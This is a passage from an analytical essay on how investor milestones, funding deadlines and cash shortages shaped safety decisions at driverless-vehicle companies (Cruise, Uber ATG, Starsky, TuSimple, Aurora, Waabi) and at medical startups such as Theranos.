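The founder may instead be the one taking too much risk, and supervision may make it worse. In *Excessive Risk-Taking and Founder Friendly VCs* (Banerjee and Szydlowski, 2023), the founder knows whether a risky project will work and recommends either it or a safe one. The investor follows the advice, later learns more about the likely return and may fire the founder. Suppose the investor fires the founder if the project looks likely to return less than $2 million, and a risky project that works returns twice as much as the safe one in the same market. In a market where the safe project would return $1.5 million, a working risky project would return $3 million. A founder who honestly recommends the safe project therefore loses the job in that market,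 while one who recommends the risky project keeps it as long as the investor still believes in the project. So some founders recommend risky projects that they know will fail.

If the investor could promise in advance to be equally strict about both projects, the founder would have no reason to lie. The best such promise also involves less firing overall and leaves both the founder and the investor better off. An investor might make it credible by building a founder-friendly reputation, or by owning so many companies that close supervision is impractical. Banerjee and Szydlowski caution that this is not a general argument against monitoring. Their model also leaves out everyone except the founder and the investor, so it doesn't account for effects on outsiders.

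It is therefore hard to tell whether friendly investors lead a startup to take more risk or less. Broughman and Wansley argue that investors use friendliness to get founders to take more risk, whereas Banerjee and Szydlowski argue that it can reduce risk by making founders more honest. Each explanation could be true of different companies.

### When business risk is also safety risk

In all of these models, risk means uncertainty about money, and a taste for it need not endanger the public. A startup that loses a fortune on discounts may hurt only its investors and competitors. A company that spends ten years testing a new drug is taking a large financial risk, and careful testing is part of that risk. A firm with steady customers and modest ambitions can still endanger people by neglecting maintenance.

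The two kinds of risk are more likely to go together when testing delays growth and a faulty product can still sell. Rapid growth also exposes more people to any fault. Even Hoffman sees limits, saying founders should be embarrassed by their first product but not ashamed of it or indicted over it. He also acknowledges that synthetic biology needs tighter risk management.

An investor might also want more safety than the founder does, to protect one of its few successes. In the 20-company example, each bold startup is worth an average of $15 million to the fund at the outset. Suppose an accident would ruin even a company that would otherwise succeed. A test that cut the chance of an accident from 10% to 1% would then be worth about $1.4 million to the fund at the outset, and about $27 million once the company was almost certain to succeed. At either point, the test would spare outsiders an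 expected $18 million in losses. If it cost $5 million, the fund would want to skip it early on and pay for it later, when the product might already be in wide use.

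## When money is paid for removing the driver: Cruise and SoftBank

In May 2018 the SoftBank Vision Fund, a technology fund run by the Japanese company SoftBank, agreed to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise, a San Francisco company developing driverless cars. Under the contract, which is public, the fund paid $900 million when the deal closed and promised the other $1.35 billion when the cars were ready to work commercially without a driver.

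General Motors (GM) bought Cruise in 2016, when the startup was three years old and had about 40 engineers, and kept control throughout. GM invested another $1.1 billion alongside SoftBank (GM, 2018), and Honda later committed $2.75 billion, most of it spread over 12 years. Cruise therefore had much less reason than most startups to fear running out of cash. Even so, SoftBank promised it a tranche like those in smaller companies' funding deals, but much larger.

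### What SoftBank agreed to pay for

GM Cruise Holdings' *Form of Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2018) made SoftBank's payment conditional on "Commercial Deployment", defined as the date when Cruise was ready to "commercially deploy vehicles in fully driverless operation". Cruise could give SoftBank a non-binding warning up to 120 days ahead if it believed in good faith that the date was near. Once the date came, Cruise had three business days to notify SoftBank, which then had 50 days to pay.

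The only other conditions were that the American committee that screens foreign investments for security risks clear the deal, and that no law or court order forbid the payment. Neither concerned how well the cars drove. The payment clause didn't require a safety case, a maximum crash rate or an outside engineer's opinion. Cruise, which would receive the money, was also the one to declare itself ready.

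SoftBank had good reasons to pay once Cruise gave notice. If it missed the deadline, it would lose its vetoes over certain company decisions for as long as it owed the money, and the 7% annual return on its preferred shares would stop accruing. After another 15 days, the return would fall permanently to 3.5%, and the shares from the first tranche would convert into 37.5% fewer ordinary shares.

The clause set no deadline for Cruise, however. If Cruise took an extra year, it would get the $1.35 billion a year later. In Roizen's example of a $3 million deal, by contrast, the startup lost its claim to the rest of the money if it missed its targets in June.

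### How Cruise met the condition

In 2018 GM announced that SoftBank would pay when the cars were "ready for commercial deployment", and expected to start large-scale commercial service in 2019. Cruise missed that date by more than two years. On 1 February 2022 it opened a waiting list for free driverless rides in San Francisco and announced that it had reached the milestone.

By then Cruise's leaders were describing the condition differently. Kyle Vogt, the co-founder and interim chief executive, wrote that SoftBank had agreed to pay "when we started operating fully driverless cars" (quoted in Robotics 24/7's *Cruise to Get $1.35B More From SoftBank to Commercialize Autonomous Vehicles*). In GM's *2021 Full-Year and Q4 Letter to Shareholders* (2022), chief executive Mary Barra linked the payment to opening driverless rides to the public. According to the Taipei Times (2022), GM said on an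 earnings call that free public rides without a safety driver had triggered the payment. But Transport Topics' *GM Buys SoftBank’s $2.1 Billion Stake in Cruise* described the condition as deploying cars in a ride-sharing business, which, according to the article, Cruise had not yet done.

These versions would have fallen due at different times.

| Version of the condition | What it measures | When Cruise met it |
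|---|---|---|
| Ready for commercial driverless service (the contract) | Cruise's judgement of its own cars | When Cruise said so, in early 2022 |
| Operating fully driverless cars (Vogt) | Whether the driver's seat is empty | By November 2021, with staff as passengers |
| Free driverless rides for the public (GM's earnings call) | Whether outsiders are on board | Late January or early February 2022 |
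| Cars deployed in a ride-sharing business (Transport Topics) | Whether a working service exists | June 2022, if the service has to charge for rides |

The driverless requirement had been in the contract from the start, but Vogt's version left out "ready" and "commercially". Engineers can argue over whether a car is ready, because that is a judgement about safety, but anyone can see whether the driver's seat is empty. The contract's definition never changed, and the version that Cruise adopted on 18 March 2022 repeated it word for word.

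It is debatable whether Cruise had met that definition, because it did not yet have a permit to charge for driverless rides. The CPUC (2022), the state commission that regulates passenger transport, gave it a deployment permit on 28 February, four weeks after the announcement, but that permit covered only cars with a safety driver. Paid driverless rides began in June, according to Luu, who published notes on a law firm's later investigation of Cruise. However, the contract required only that Cruise be ready to deploy, and a company can be ready before it has every permit. Cruise's reading seems defensible, since the payment clause doesn't require a permit.

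Cruise had little driverless experience at that point. Its staff had covered a little over 20,000 driverless miles in about 600 trips, according to IHS Markit's *Backed by focused synergies, Mary Barra confident of General Motors’ "electric" turnaround*. Suppose a car causes a serious accident every 100,000 miles on average, which would be a terrible record. Its chance of driving 20,000 miles without one is still

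$$e^{-20{,}000/100{,}000} \approx 82\%$$

so a clean record over that distance would have shown very little. Any good case for readiness had to rest on simulation and on testing with safety drivers, and the payment clause did not require Cruise to show SoftBank either.

### SoftBank sells its stake

SoftBank never paid the second tranche of $1.35 billion, though some news outlets had already treated it as received. On 17 March 2022, GM agreed to buy SoftBank's stake for $2.1 billion and to invest the $1.35 billion in its place, which raised GM's ownership of Cruise to about 80% (GM, 2022). The 50 days, counted from 1 February, would have ended on 23 March, so SoftBank probably left before its payment was overdue.

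Hope (2022) noted in *GM Ups Stake in Cruise* that nobody involved gave an official reason for the sale. SoftBank's money trouble is the most likely one. The Vision Fund's technology investments had lost $25 billion in value, and SoftBank's chief executive had said in February that the company would sell a large part of its assets. There is no sign that SoftBank doubted the cars were safe or disputed the milestone.

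On paper, SoftBank was giving up a bargain, because the contract had fixed the price of the second batch of shares in 2018, at about $1,515 each compared with $1,000 for the first. The 2018 deal valued Cruise at $11.5 billion, and by February 2022 its valuation was more than $30 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *GM’s Cruise autonomous vehicle unit raises $1.35B from SoftBank* (2022). Still, SoftBank made a profit of roughly $900 million on a total investment of about $1.2 billion, which included some later funding.

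Cruise had also replaced its chief executive, Dan Ammann, in December 2021, shortly before the milestone, after he pushed to list the company on the stock market. He thought Cruise needed a listing to recruit and keep good staff. Barra wanted to keep Cruise inside GM, at least until it had made more technical progress and had some revenue. Vogt took over, and the following March GM set up a programme to buy shares from employees, whose equity awards were worth about $4 billion. Employees could now turn Cruise's valuation into cash without a listing, and some of them presumably had a say in whether the cars were ready.

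### The 2023 expansion

Cruise had 70 robotaxis on the road in San Francisco by the end of 2022. That December, Cruise (2022) asked the CPUC for permission to run its driverless service around the clock at up to 35 miles per hour, starting with 100 cars. By the following autumn it was also offering limited service in Phoenix, Austin, Houston, Dallas and Miami, and had publicly announced a plan to reach $1 billion in revenue by 2025.

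The best account of the pressure inside Cruise is *In a single night* (Mathews, 2024), a Fortune article based partly on interviews with 11 former employees and contract workers. One person described an internal goal of $150 million in annual revenue by the end of 2023, and claimed that Vogt was making deployment decisions "on the fly at night". Vogt declined to comment. Two people sensed that GM was watching them, and one described the mood as "GM expects us to produce. We have to get on the road."

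Former employees disagreed about whether the cars were ready. One said they were not and that staff had said so at the time. This person thought the company's database showed too many bad encounters with the public, and described cars freezing in the middle of junctions and failing to detect objects close to the ground. Another thought Cruise had launched a little too early. But a third said the cars had been "thoroughly tested" by the time paid service began, with billions of simulated miles, trials on private roads and tens of thousands of miles with human drivers. This person said small problems in 2022 led Cruise to shrink the fleet or stop it.

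These accounts conflict less than they seem, because they partly concern different periods. The favourable one concerns the 2022 launch, when Cruise had only a few cars on the road. The complaints grew in 2023, as the fleet expanded. All of them come from anonymous former staff who spoke after the company's disgrace, and hindsight may have led them to overstate their earlier doubts.

### The crash and what Cruise told regulators

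On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misread the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour, and she was seriously injured. An engineering firm that Cruise hired also found a mapping error in which the software failed to recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

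By the next morning, Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Cruise representatives met with several government agencies that day and played, or tried to play, a video of the dragging, but they did not mention it aloud. Internet problems probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings. Vogt and the head of communications also decided not to correct a press statement that left out the dragging. When safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet, Vogt and the chief operating officer said no.

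California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, the same day Barra promoted the company's expansion plans to financial analysts. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. The firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to deceive regulators. It did not assess whether the cars were safe or whether Cruise had expanded too fast.

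After the crash, Vogt resigned, nine other people left because of the response to it, and Cruise laid off about a quarter of its staff. GM cut Cruise's annual budget by $1 billion. A new chief safety officer got the power to veto any step in putting cars back on the road, including cars with human drivers. In December 2024, after putting more than $10 billion into Cruise, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business (GM, 2024). Two months later, it took full ownership and moved the team to driver-assistance features for private cars (GM, 2025).

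Cruise settled with the injured woman for between $8 million and $12 million, less than 1% of the tranche that SoftBank had promised. GM could easily afford that, so Cruise was not judgment-proof, unlike the startup in the earlier launch example. Cruise failed because it lost its permits and GM's confidence.

### Did the tranche bring driver removal forward?

There is some reason to think the payment influenced Cruise's decision to remove the driver. The contract promised Cruise a very large sum once its cars were ready to run without one, and let Cruise decide when they were. Cruise opened its driverless service to the public and claimed the money on the same day, less than two months after replacing its chief executive, while some employees thought the cars weren't ready. Barra also presented the payment to shareholders as a vote of confidence in Cruise, so the milestone was useful to GM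 beyond the cash.

But the timing doesn't fit well with a rush for the money. Cruise had missed its planned date of 2019 and left $1.35 billion unclaimed for more than two years. It was running cars without safety drivers by November 2021, months before it declared the milestone. Ammann had also hoped to get a permit to charge for driverless rides in early 2022 (Lee and Jin, 2022, *Cruise to raise $1.35 billion from SoftBank as it readies robotaxis*), so the launch was probably not just Vogt's idea.

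Cruise doesn't seem to have needed the money urgently either. Barra said in February 2022 that it had no plans to raise more from the capital markets in the near term, and in March Vogt called its cash position strong (Hetzner, 2022, *GM shuts the door on a Cruise IPO*). Waiting also had some advantages for Cruise, because SoftBank would start earning its 7% return on the second batch of shares only after paying for them, and would buy them at a price set in 2018.

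The tranche could still have moved the public launch by a few weeks or months. No e-mails or board minutes from the winter of 2021 have come to light that show whether anyone at Cruise or GM argued for a date because of the payment. A startup with the same contract clause and six months of cash left would have had a much stronger reason to hurry.

### Did it contribute to the crash?

The case for linking SoftBank's money to the crash is much weaker. SoftBank had left 18 months earlier, and GM had replaced its funding. Another driver hit the pedestrian first, and the engineers found that this collision put her in the Cruise car's path.

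A safety driver would probably have realised that someone was under the car and kept it still. But the tranche is responsible only if it is the reason there was no driver on board in October 2023. If it brought the launch forward by six months, Cruise would otherwise have launched in August 2022, more than a year before the crash. The extra six months would have helped only if testing had exposed the fault in how the software classified collisions. More testing might well have missed that fault, because it appeared in a very unusual accident.

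Cruise's growth in 2023 is a more plausible contributor, because a fleet that drives four times as far should encounter a rare situation about four times as often. The evidence for the revenue goal comes from one anonymous source, but if the goal drove that growth, the pressure came from Cruise's own management and perhaps from GM, its corporate owner, which held four of the seven board seats.

Quinn Emanuel's report is little help in testing this. Smith points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that it contains nothing about GM's internal discussions and almost nothing about GM's dealings with Cruise. GM was one of the firm's clients. In the one exchange the report describes, GM pushed for more openness. Cruise had left the dragging out of its first two written reports to the federal road safety regulator, and included it in the third at GM's urging.

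## Demonstrations, cash shortages and the safety driver: Uber, Starsky, TuSimple and Aurora

Cruise had a contract that tied a set sum of money to removing the driver, but most companies have only informal milestones. At Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), managers had to impress Uber's own executives, because ATG was part of a large company and never had to raise a funding round. It had more than 1,000 employees and was spending about $600 million a year, according to people who spoke to Business Insider for a 2018 investigation, though others put the figure closer to $1 billion. But Uber was losing a lot of money, and its new chief executive could have closed the unit.

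### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber ATG test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents.

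The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian. The software switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each switch erased her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path. ATG's engineers had not designed it to account for jaywalkers, although the people who supervised the cars routinely encountered them.

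The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. ATG had programmed it to wait one second before braking, to avoid braking violently for a false alarm and to give the human operator time to take over. After that, the car would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking could no longer do so, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before impact. It hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but ATG had switched it off because the Volvo's radar and ATG's might interfere with each other.

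The last safeguard was the safety driver, whom ATG called an operator. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the collision. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

### From two operators to one

Until the autumn of 2017, ATG put two people in each test car. One watched the road, ready to take over, and the other recorded the car's mistakes on a laptop. In September and October, ATG gave both jobs to one person. It told investigators that a new tablet had simplified the recording and that using one operator per car allowed it to run more test cars. The Tempe base had 40 cars and 254 operators spread across the week's shifts, and the operators could cover twice as many shifts alone as in pairs.

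The NTSB concluded that the change had removed a safeguard. A second person might have spotted the hazard, and would have reminded the first to keep watching. The remaining operator also had more to do, and had to look away from the road to use the tablet. People are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and the operator in the crash had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

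Each car had a camera facing the operator, so ATG could have checked on her, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, fired nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

ATG had no separate safety manager. Its head of operations did that job as well, with no experience in safety management. According to NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, ATG had a technical team for system safety but no formal safety plan. Its cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, most of them minor, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

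The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It found that ATG had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a lack of measures against complacency, all of which it traced to an "inadequate safety culture". It also criticised Arizona's oversight and found that Herzberg, who had taken methamphetamine, had crossed unsafely.

None of the 19 findings mentions funding, a launch date or a demonstration. This is weak evidence that such pressure was absent, since the investigators focused much more on how ATG managed risk than on why its managers set the priorities they did. One board member, Bruce Landsberg, suggested that ATG dropped the second operator because it had grown complacent when the cars did as well as expected or better. That is hard to reconcile with press reports that the cars were missing their targets.

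### "Dara's ride"

The evidence of deadlines comes from journalists. Morris (2018), summarising a New York Times report in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*, writes that ATG had planned to launch a self-driving service in Arizona by December 2018 and that Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, was due to visit in April. Some employees had raised safety concerns about the switch to one operator. Autofile, drawing on the same report, adds that ATG's leaders in the Phoenix area wanted to give Khosrowshahi a ride without glitches. In March the cars were struggling to average 20 km between human interventions. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, had reported an average of nearly 9,000 km in California, though on different roads.

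Business Insider interviewed seven current and former employees and saw internal e-mails. The employees believed ATG's leaders were afraid Khosrowshahi would cancel the project, and people in the unit talked about "Dara's ride". In November 2017, a member of the product team circulated a target of at most one "bad experience" per ride for a big demonstration at the end of 2018. Two days later, several engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard by itself. A few weeks later, they restored some of the swerving but not the hard braking.

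The timing is suspicious, but the engineers argued on safety grounds that a sudden manoeuvre could cause a crash if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention. ATG later told the NTSB that it had been worried about false alarms. Suppressing false alarms also makes the ride smoother, so concern for safety and the desire for a smoother ride would have led to the same decision, and the e-mails do not show which mattered more.

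The demonstration is a less likely reason for the switch to one operator, because the switch came before the November target and soon after Khosrowshahi joined Uber. A simpler explanation is that ATG wanted to drive more miles. Like its competitors, it treated miles driven without human help as a measure of progress, and with one operator per car it could drive more of them without hiring. Uber later admitted that some of its measures had created "perverse incentives". Several insiders also blamed milestone bonuses. Uber said only a few people had received these bonuses, and it has since abolished them.

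Those extra miles may have been of little use. Sherman (2018) reports in *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* that Robbie Miller, an ATG manager, e-mailed senior executives a few days before the crash to warn them about frequent accidents. According to Smart Cities Dive, Miller wanted more than one operator in each car and thought Uber could collect the safety data it needed with a test fleet up to 85% smaller.

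There is decent evidence that ATG was under pressure, and strong evidence that removing the second operator made a crash more likely. The evidence that the pressure led to the removal is weaker. ATG said it made the change because it wanted to run more cars, which shows that it was in a hurry to expand, but not that a particular deadline was the reason.

When ATG resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it put two people in every car and kept to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour. It also left Volvo's braking on, having solved the interference problem by changing the frequency of its own radars. But ATG was still under pressure to show something. In September, while the cars were grounded, its senior leaders had heard at a meeting that they needed "to demonstrate something very publicly by 2019", according to documents that Business Insider saw.

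### Starsky and the safety work nobody could see

Starsky Robotics was a much more typical startup. Founded in 2015, it developed trucks that drove themselves on highways and that a person in an office steered remotely at the start and end of each trip. It raised about $21 million, including a $16.5 million Series A in March 2018, according to *Starsky Robotics co-founder on self-driving truck shutdown* (Crowe, 2020).

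After its Series A, the company first hired a director of safety policy, who described its approach in an article on HackerNoon. Starsky's co-founder and chief executive, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, said it went on to invest heavily in safety. In June 2019 Starsky ran a truck on a public highway with nobody inside, which he called a world first.

Five months later, a $20 million Series B fell through. Starsky laid off or furloughed most of its staff, spent the winter looking for a buyer and announced its closure in March 2020. The round failed 20 months after the Series A, within the 18 to 24 months that startups usually go between rounds.

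Seltz-Axmacher's explanation was that investors could not see the safety work. "Investors expect founders to lie to them," he wrote in a blog post quoted in FreightWaves' *What autonomous truck startups can learn from Starsky's failure*. Investors had no way to check his claim that the driverless run carried only a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident.

His complaint makes statistical sense. In an interview with the trucking magazine HDT, Seltz-Axmacher described how Starsky decided that a truck was ready. It counted consecutive trips on which the safety driver never had to do anything. If a truck completes *n* such trips in a row, and each trip is equally risky, one can be 95% confident that the chance of needing the driver on the next trip is below

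$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 clean trips, the limit is about 1%. To show a risk of one in a million this way, Starsky would have needed about three million clean trips. Most interventions would not have prevented a death, so the risk of a fatal accident is lower than the risk of needing the driver. Estimating how much lower requires engineering analysis that few investors can judge. The driverless run proved little, because a careless competitor would very probably have completed a single run safely too.

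Starsky also struggled to interest journalists in safety. In December 2018 it published a technical document on its approach to safety and offered it to a reporter, who wrote mostly about the remote driving. The next month Seltz-Axmacher met his heads of safety and public relations to work out how to make safety exciting enough to cover, but they never found a way. Investors were impressed by competitors whose trucks could sometimes change lanes or drive on ordinary streets. Seltz-Axmacher estimated that making such features reliable would take 10 to 1,000 times as much work as getting them to work sometimes. Economists would call this a multitask problem, because investors rewarded the part of the job they could observe.

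Seltz-Axmacher offered several other explanations for Starsky's failure. He thought venture investors preferred a $1 billion business with a 90% margin to a $5 billion business with a 50% margin. Starsky wanted to operate trucks as well as develop the software, and it ran a haulage firm with about 50 trucks, according to CCJ's *Daily dispatch, March 20* (2020). Its former head of trucking operations believed investors had little interest in such an asset-heavy business and would rather have paid for engineering and then sold the idea on, according to CCJ's *Funding dries up for autonomous developer Starksy Robotics*.

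Trucking had also been in recession for about 18 months, disappointing share sales by technology companies had put investors off, and the promised breakthroughs in self-driving had not arrived. Seltz-Axmacher blamed timing "more than anything else".

The business model is probably the best of these explanations. Two insiders gave it independently, and competitors that did not plan to run their own haulage business had raised far more (about $298 million for TuSimple and $200 million for Plus.ai), though some of that money may have arrived before the market cooled. The claim about invisible safety work depends mostly on the word of a founder whose company had just failed, and it reflects well on that founder. It could still be partly true, since an investor who already disliked the margins would hardly have been swayed by a safety document they couldn't evaluate.

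Starsky's experience also shows that a run with an empty driver's seat does not guarantee funding, since the company completed one and still could not raise its next round. Seltz-Axmacher told HDT that the run was a single test, and that driving the same eight-mile stretch all day, every day, would probably have taken another couple of years of work. Investors may have understood this.

If investors overlook safety work, they could make an industry less careful without pressing any founder to skimp on safety. Startups that spend heavily on safety would run out of money more often, and the survivors would tend to be those that had spent their money on features such as lane changes. One failed company is far too little evidence to show that this happens.

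### TuSimple had the cash and kept to its date

TuSimple, a San Diego company that also developed self-driving trucks, had plenty of money when it removed the driver. It listed on the Nasdaq in April 2021, raised more than $1 billion and told investors it would run a truck with nobody on board before the end of the year. On 22 December 2021, one of its trucks drove about 80 miles from Tucson to Phoenix at night with an empty cab.

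With that much cash, the company had no reason to fear missing its next funding round. But it had made a public promise to shareholders, which it kept with nine days to spare. Meeting the deadline does not by itself show that the company rushed, and the run ended without an accident.

The following April, a TuSimple truck with a safety driver on board swerved across a highway near Tucson and hit a concrete barrier. In August, The Wall Street Journal reported that the truck had carried out a steering command about two and a half minutes old. TuSimple blamed the people in the cab for not restarting the system properly. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told the newspaper that the software should never have acted on such an old command. Former employees said that TuSimple had taken risks with safety in its rush to get driverless trucks to market, and that some staff had raised concerns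 with its legal department in late 2021, around the time of the driverless run.

Those complaints are the best evidence that the deadline affected safety, but they come from former staff and TuSimple disputed them. The crash is not evidence about the effects of removing drivers, because a driver was on board. Shareholders sued, alleging that TuSimple had exaggerated how safe its trucks were, and the company later agreed to pay $189 million to settle. By the end of 2023 it was winding down its American business, after a boardroom fight, largely unrelated to road safety, over its ties to another startup.

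### Aurora and Waabi let their dates slip

Aurora, which took over ATG from Uber in a deal announced in December 2020, also went public in 2021, and it too gave investors a date for launching driverless trucks. It planned to launch in late 2023, then moved the date to the end of 2024. In October 2024 it postponed the launch again, to April 2025, because it needed more time to finish validating the system and complete its safety case. Aurora had committed to completing the safety case for its first route, between Dallas and Houston, before removing the driver.

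Aurora could afford to wait. It had about $1.4 billion at the time and was spending roughly $50 million a month, which gave it a runway of about 28 months. A four-month delay therefore cost it around $200 million, which was a seventh of its cash and nearly ten times what Starsky ever raised.

Aurora's finances had been less secure in September 2022, when its chief executive, Chris Urmson, wrote a memo setting out options that included layoffs and a sale to Apple or Microsoft. The memo leaked to the press. Aurora did not bring the launch forward in response. It raised $820 million the next summer and another $483 million in August 2024, so missing its original launch date did not stop it from raising money.

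The safety case probably helped Aurora push back its own deadline, since managers could point to a list of unfinished work when they announced a delay. But Aurora wrote the safety case and decided when it was complete, much as Cruise decided when its cars were ready, so a company in more of a hurry could have declared the same document finished sooner.

Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston at the end of April 2025. A few weeks later the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, asked it to put someone back in the driver's seat because the vehicle contained prototype parts. This request came from a supplier with its own reputation and legal liability to protect, not from an investor. Aurora agreed, but said the observer was not needed for safety and would not drive. By late 2025 its trucks had covered more than 100,000 miles under software control, and it planned to remove the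 observer during 2026 on trucks from another manufacturer.

Waabi, a Toronto startup, is the closer comparison with Starsky because it was still privately funded. It raised $200 million in June 2024 and planned to put driverless trucks on the road in Texas in 2025. Waabi missed that date too, and said this was because Volvo had not finished validating the truck, which needs backup steering and brakes when no driver is there to take over.

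Investors did not seem to mind. In January 2026 Waabi announced a $750 million funding round, plus about $250 million from Uber that depends on Waabi deploying robotaxis on Uber's network. Uber's money is a tranche like the one SoftBank promised Cruise, and it could create the kind of pressure that Waabi's truck business had largely avoided.

Ample cash made these delays possible, but TuSimple also had ample cash and kept to its date. Aurora and Waabi may also have waited because they had seen what happened to Uber and Cruise. Both depended on truck makers, who had their own reasons to be careful and could hold up a launch whatever the investors wanted.

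| Company | Cash position | Stated deadline | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATG (part of Uber) | Budget from Uber of about $600 million a year or more | Chief executive's visit in April 2018, Arizona service by December 2018 | Cut operators from two to one per car in autumn 2017 | Fatal crash in March 2018, two operators again from December |
| Starsky | About $21 million raised in total | No public date, but needed new funding by late 2019 | Spent heavily on safety, made one driverless run in June 2019 | Funding round failed in November 2019, closed in March 2020 |
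| TuSimple | More than $1 billion after its 2021 listing | Driverless run by the end of 2021 | Made the run on 22 December 2021 | No accident on the run, crash with a safety driver aboard in April 2022 |
| Aurora | About $1.4 billion in October 2024 | Late 2023, then the end of 2024 | Postponed to April 2025 to complete its safety case | Launched in April 2025, observer back in the seat in May |
| Waabi | $200 million raised in June 2024 | Driverless trucks in 2025 | Waited for a validated truck | Missed the date, raised $750 million in January 2026 |

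## Medical companies that launch before the evidence is in

Aurora judged its own safety case. A company with a new drug has much less freedom, because a regulator has to see the results of patient trials before the drug goes on sale. Many other medical products face a lighter check, and their makers can sell them before anyone knows how well they work.

Trials are slow and expensive. A new drug in the United States normally goes through a small Phase I trial to test its safety, a larger Phase II trial to see whether it also works, and a Phase III trial with up to several thousand patients. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, cite average costs at large drug companies of $15 million, $24 million and $86 million for the three phases. In their own sample of cancer drugs, about two years passed between the start of one phase and the start of the next. This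 is roughly as long as the money from one funding round lasts, so a startup often has to raise its next round on the results of a single trial. The results are usually disappointing. Only 3.4% of cancer drug programmes between 2000 and 2015 got from Phase I to approval, according to Wong, Siah and Lo, in *What Are the Chances of Getting a Cancer Drug Approved?*

Most medical devices that use AI reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, which is quicker than full approval. The maker must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which doesn't necessarily require a trial on people. Blood tests that a laboratory developed and ran itself could reach the market even faster, because the FDA historically chose not to require clearance for them.

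Clearance is an attractive milestone because investors can easily confirm it. A device startup that has to start raising money by month nine, as in the earlier runway example, could have a cleared product to show by then if it skipped a year-long trial. If it ran the trial, it would have only an unfinished study. Most investors would presumably prefer the cleared product, which gives the founder a reason to skip the trial even if nobody suggests it.

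### Theranos and the Walgreens launch

A contract with a large customer can serve the same purpose as clearance. Theranos, a California company that Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, promised to run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. Much of the detailed evidence about its launch comes from its opponents in court. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Complaint* (2018) contains allegations that Holmes and the company settled without admitting or denying. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023) also argues one side, but it cites testimony and messages from Holmes's criminal trial.

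Theranos could barely pay its staff in 2009, when Ramesh Balwani, Holmes's romantic partner, guaranteed a line of credit and joined as president. In 2010 it signed contracts with the pharmacy chain Walgreens and the supermarket chain Safeway. It had told Walgreens that it could start testing in stores by the end of that year, but it could not. Walgreens also began to worry that the device might need FDA approval, so in 2012 the two companies split the launch into two phases. In the first, which could begin before the FDA had approved anything, Theranos would collect blood in the stores and test it in its own laboratories. In the second, it would put its machines in the stores, but only after regulators approved them.

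The launch was due in September 2013, and Walgreens made its next payment conditional on it. Theranos badly needed money. It had no revenue that year and lost $92 million, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025), a federal appeals court ruling that upheld the convictions of Holmes and Balwani. In November Balwani told Holmes that $15 million was left, while the company was spending up to $2 million a week. At $2 million a week, that would last seven and a half weeks. If Theranos had spent at the same rate since September and raised no new money, it would have had about four months of cash when it launched.

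Theranos's newest device, the miniLab, was not ready, so in July 2013 Holmes and Balwani asked engineers to modify other manufacturers' machines to handle fingertip samples. Scientists spent the two months before the launch preparing tests for these machines. Theranos also resorted to an older device of its own, the Edison. By the launch date it had not validated any patient tests on its own devices, according to the prosecutors, and several scientists had resigned over this. Holmes responded to such concerns by saying that she had "a promise to deliver to the customer" and little choice but to go ahead.

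The launch brought Theranos money. At the end of 2013, Walgreens agreed to pay part of a $100 million "innovation fee" early. The SEC alleges that Walgreens would have refused if it had known that Theranos was running most tests on other companies' machines. That December, Holmes sent existing investors a press release and a newspaper article about the launch and offered them more shares. Theranos raised more than $700 million between late 2013 and 2015.

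Walgreens also tracked the share of customers who had blood taken from a vein instead of a fingertip. Theranos promised to keep this below 10% but never got it below 40%, and in August 2014 Walgreens cut its target for the following year from 500 stores to 200. Testing a vein sample on an ordinary machine was often more reliable for the patient, but it counted against Theranos. Walgreens probably did not realise this, because Holmes had assured it that the fingertip tests worked.

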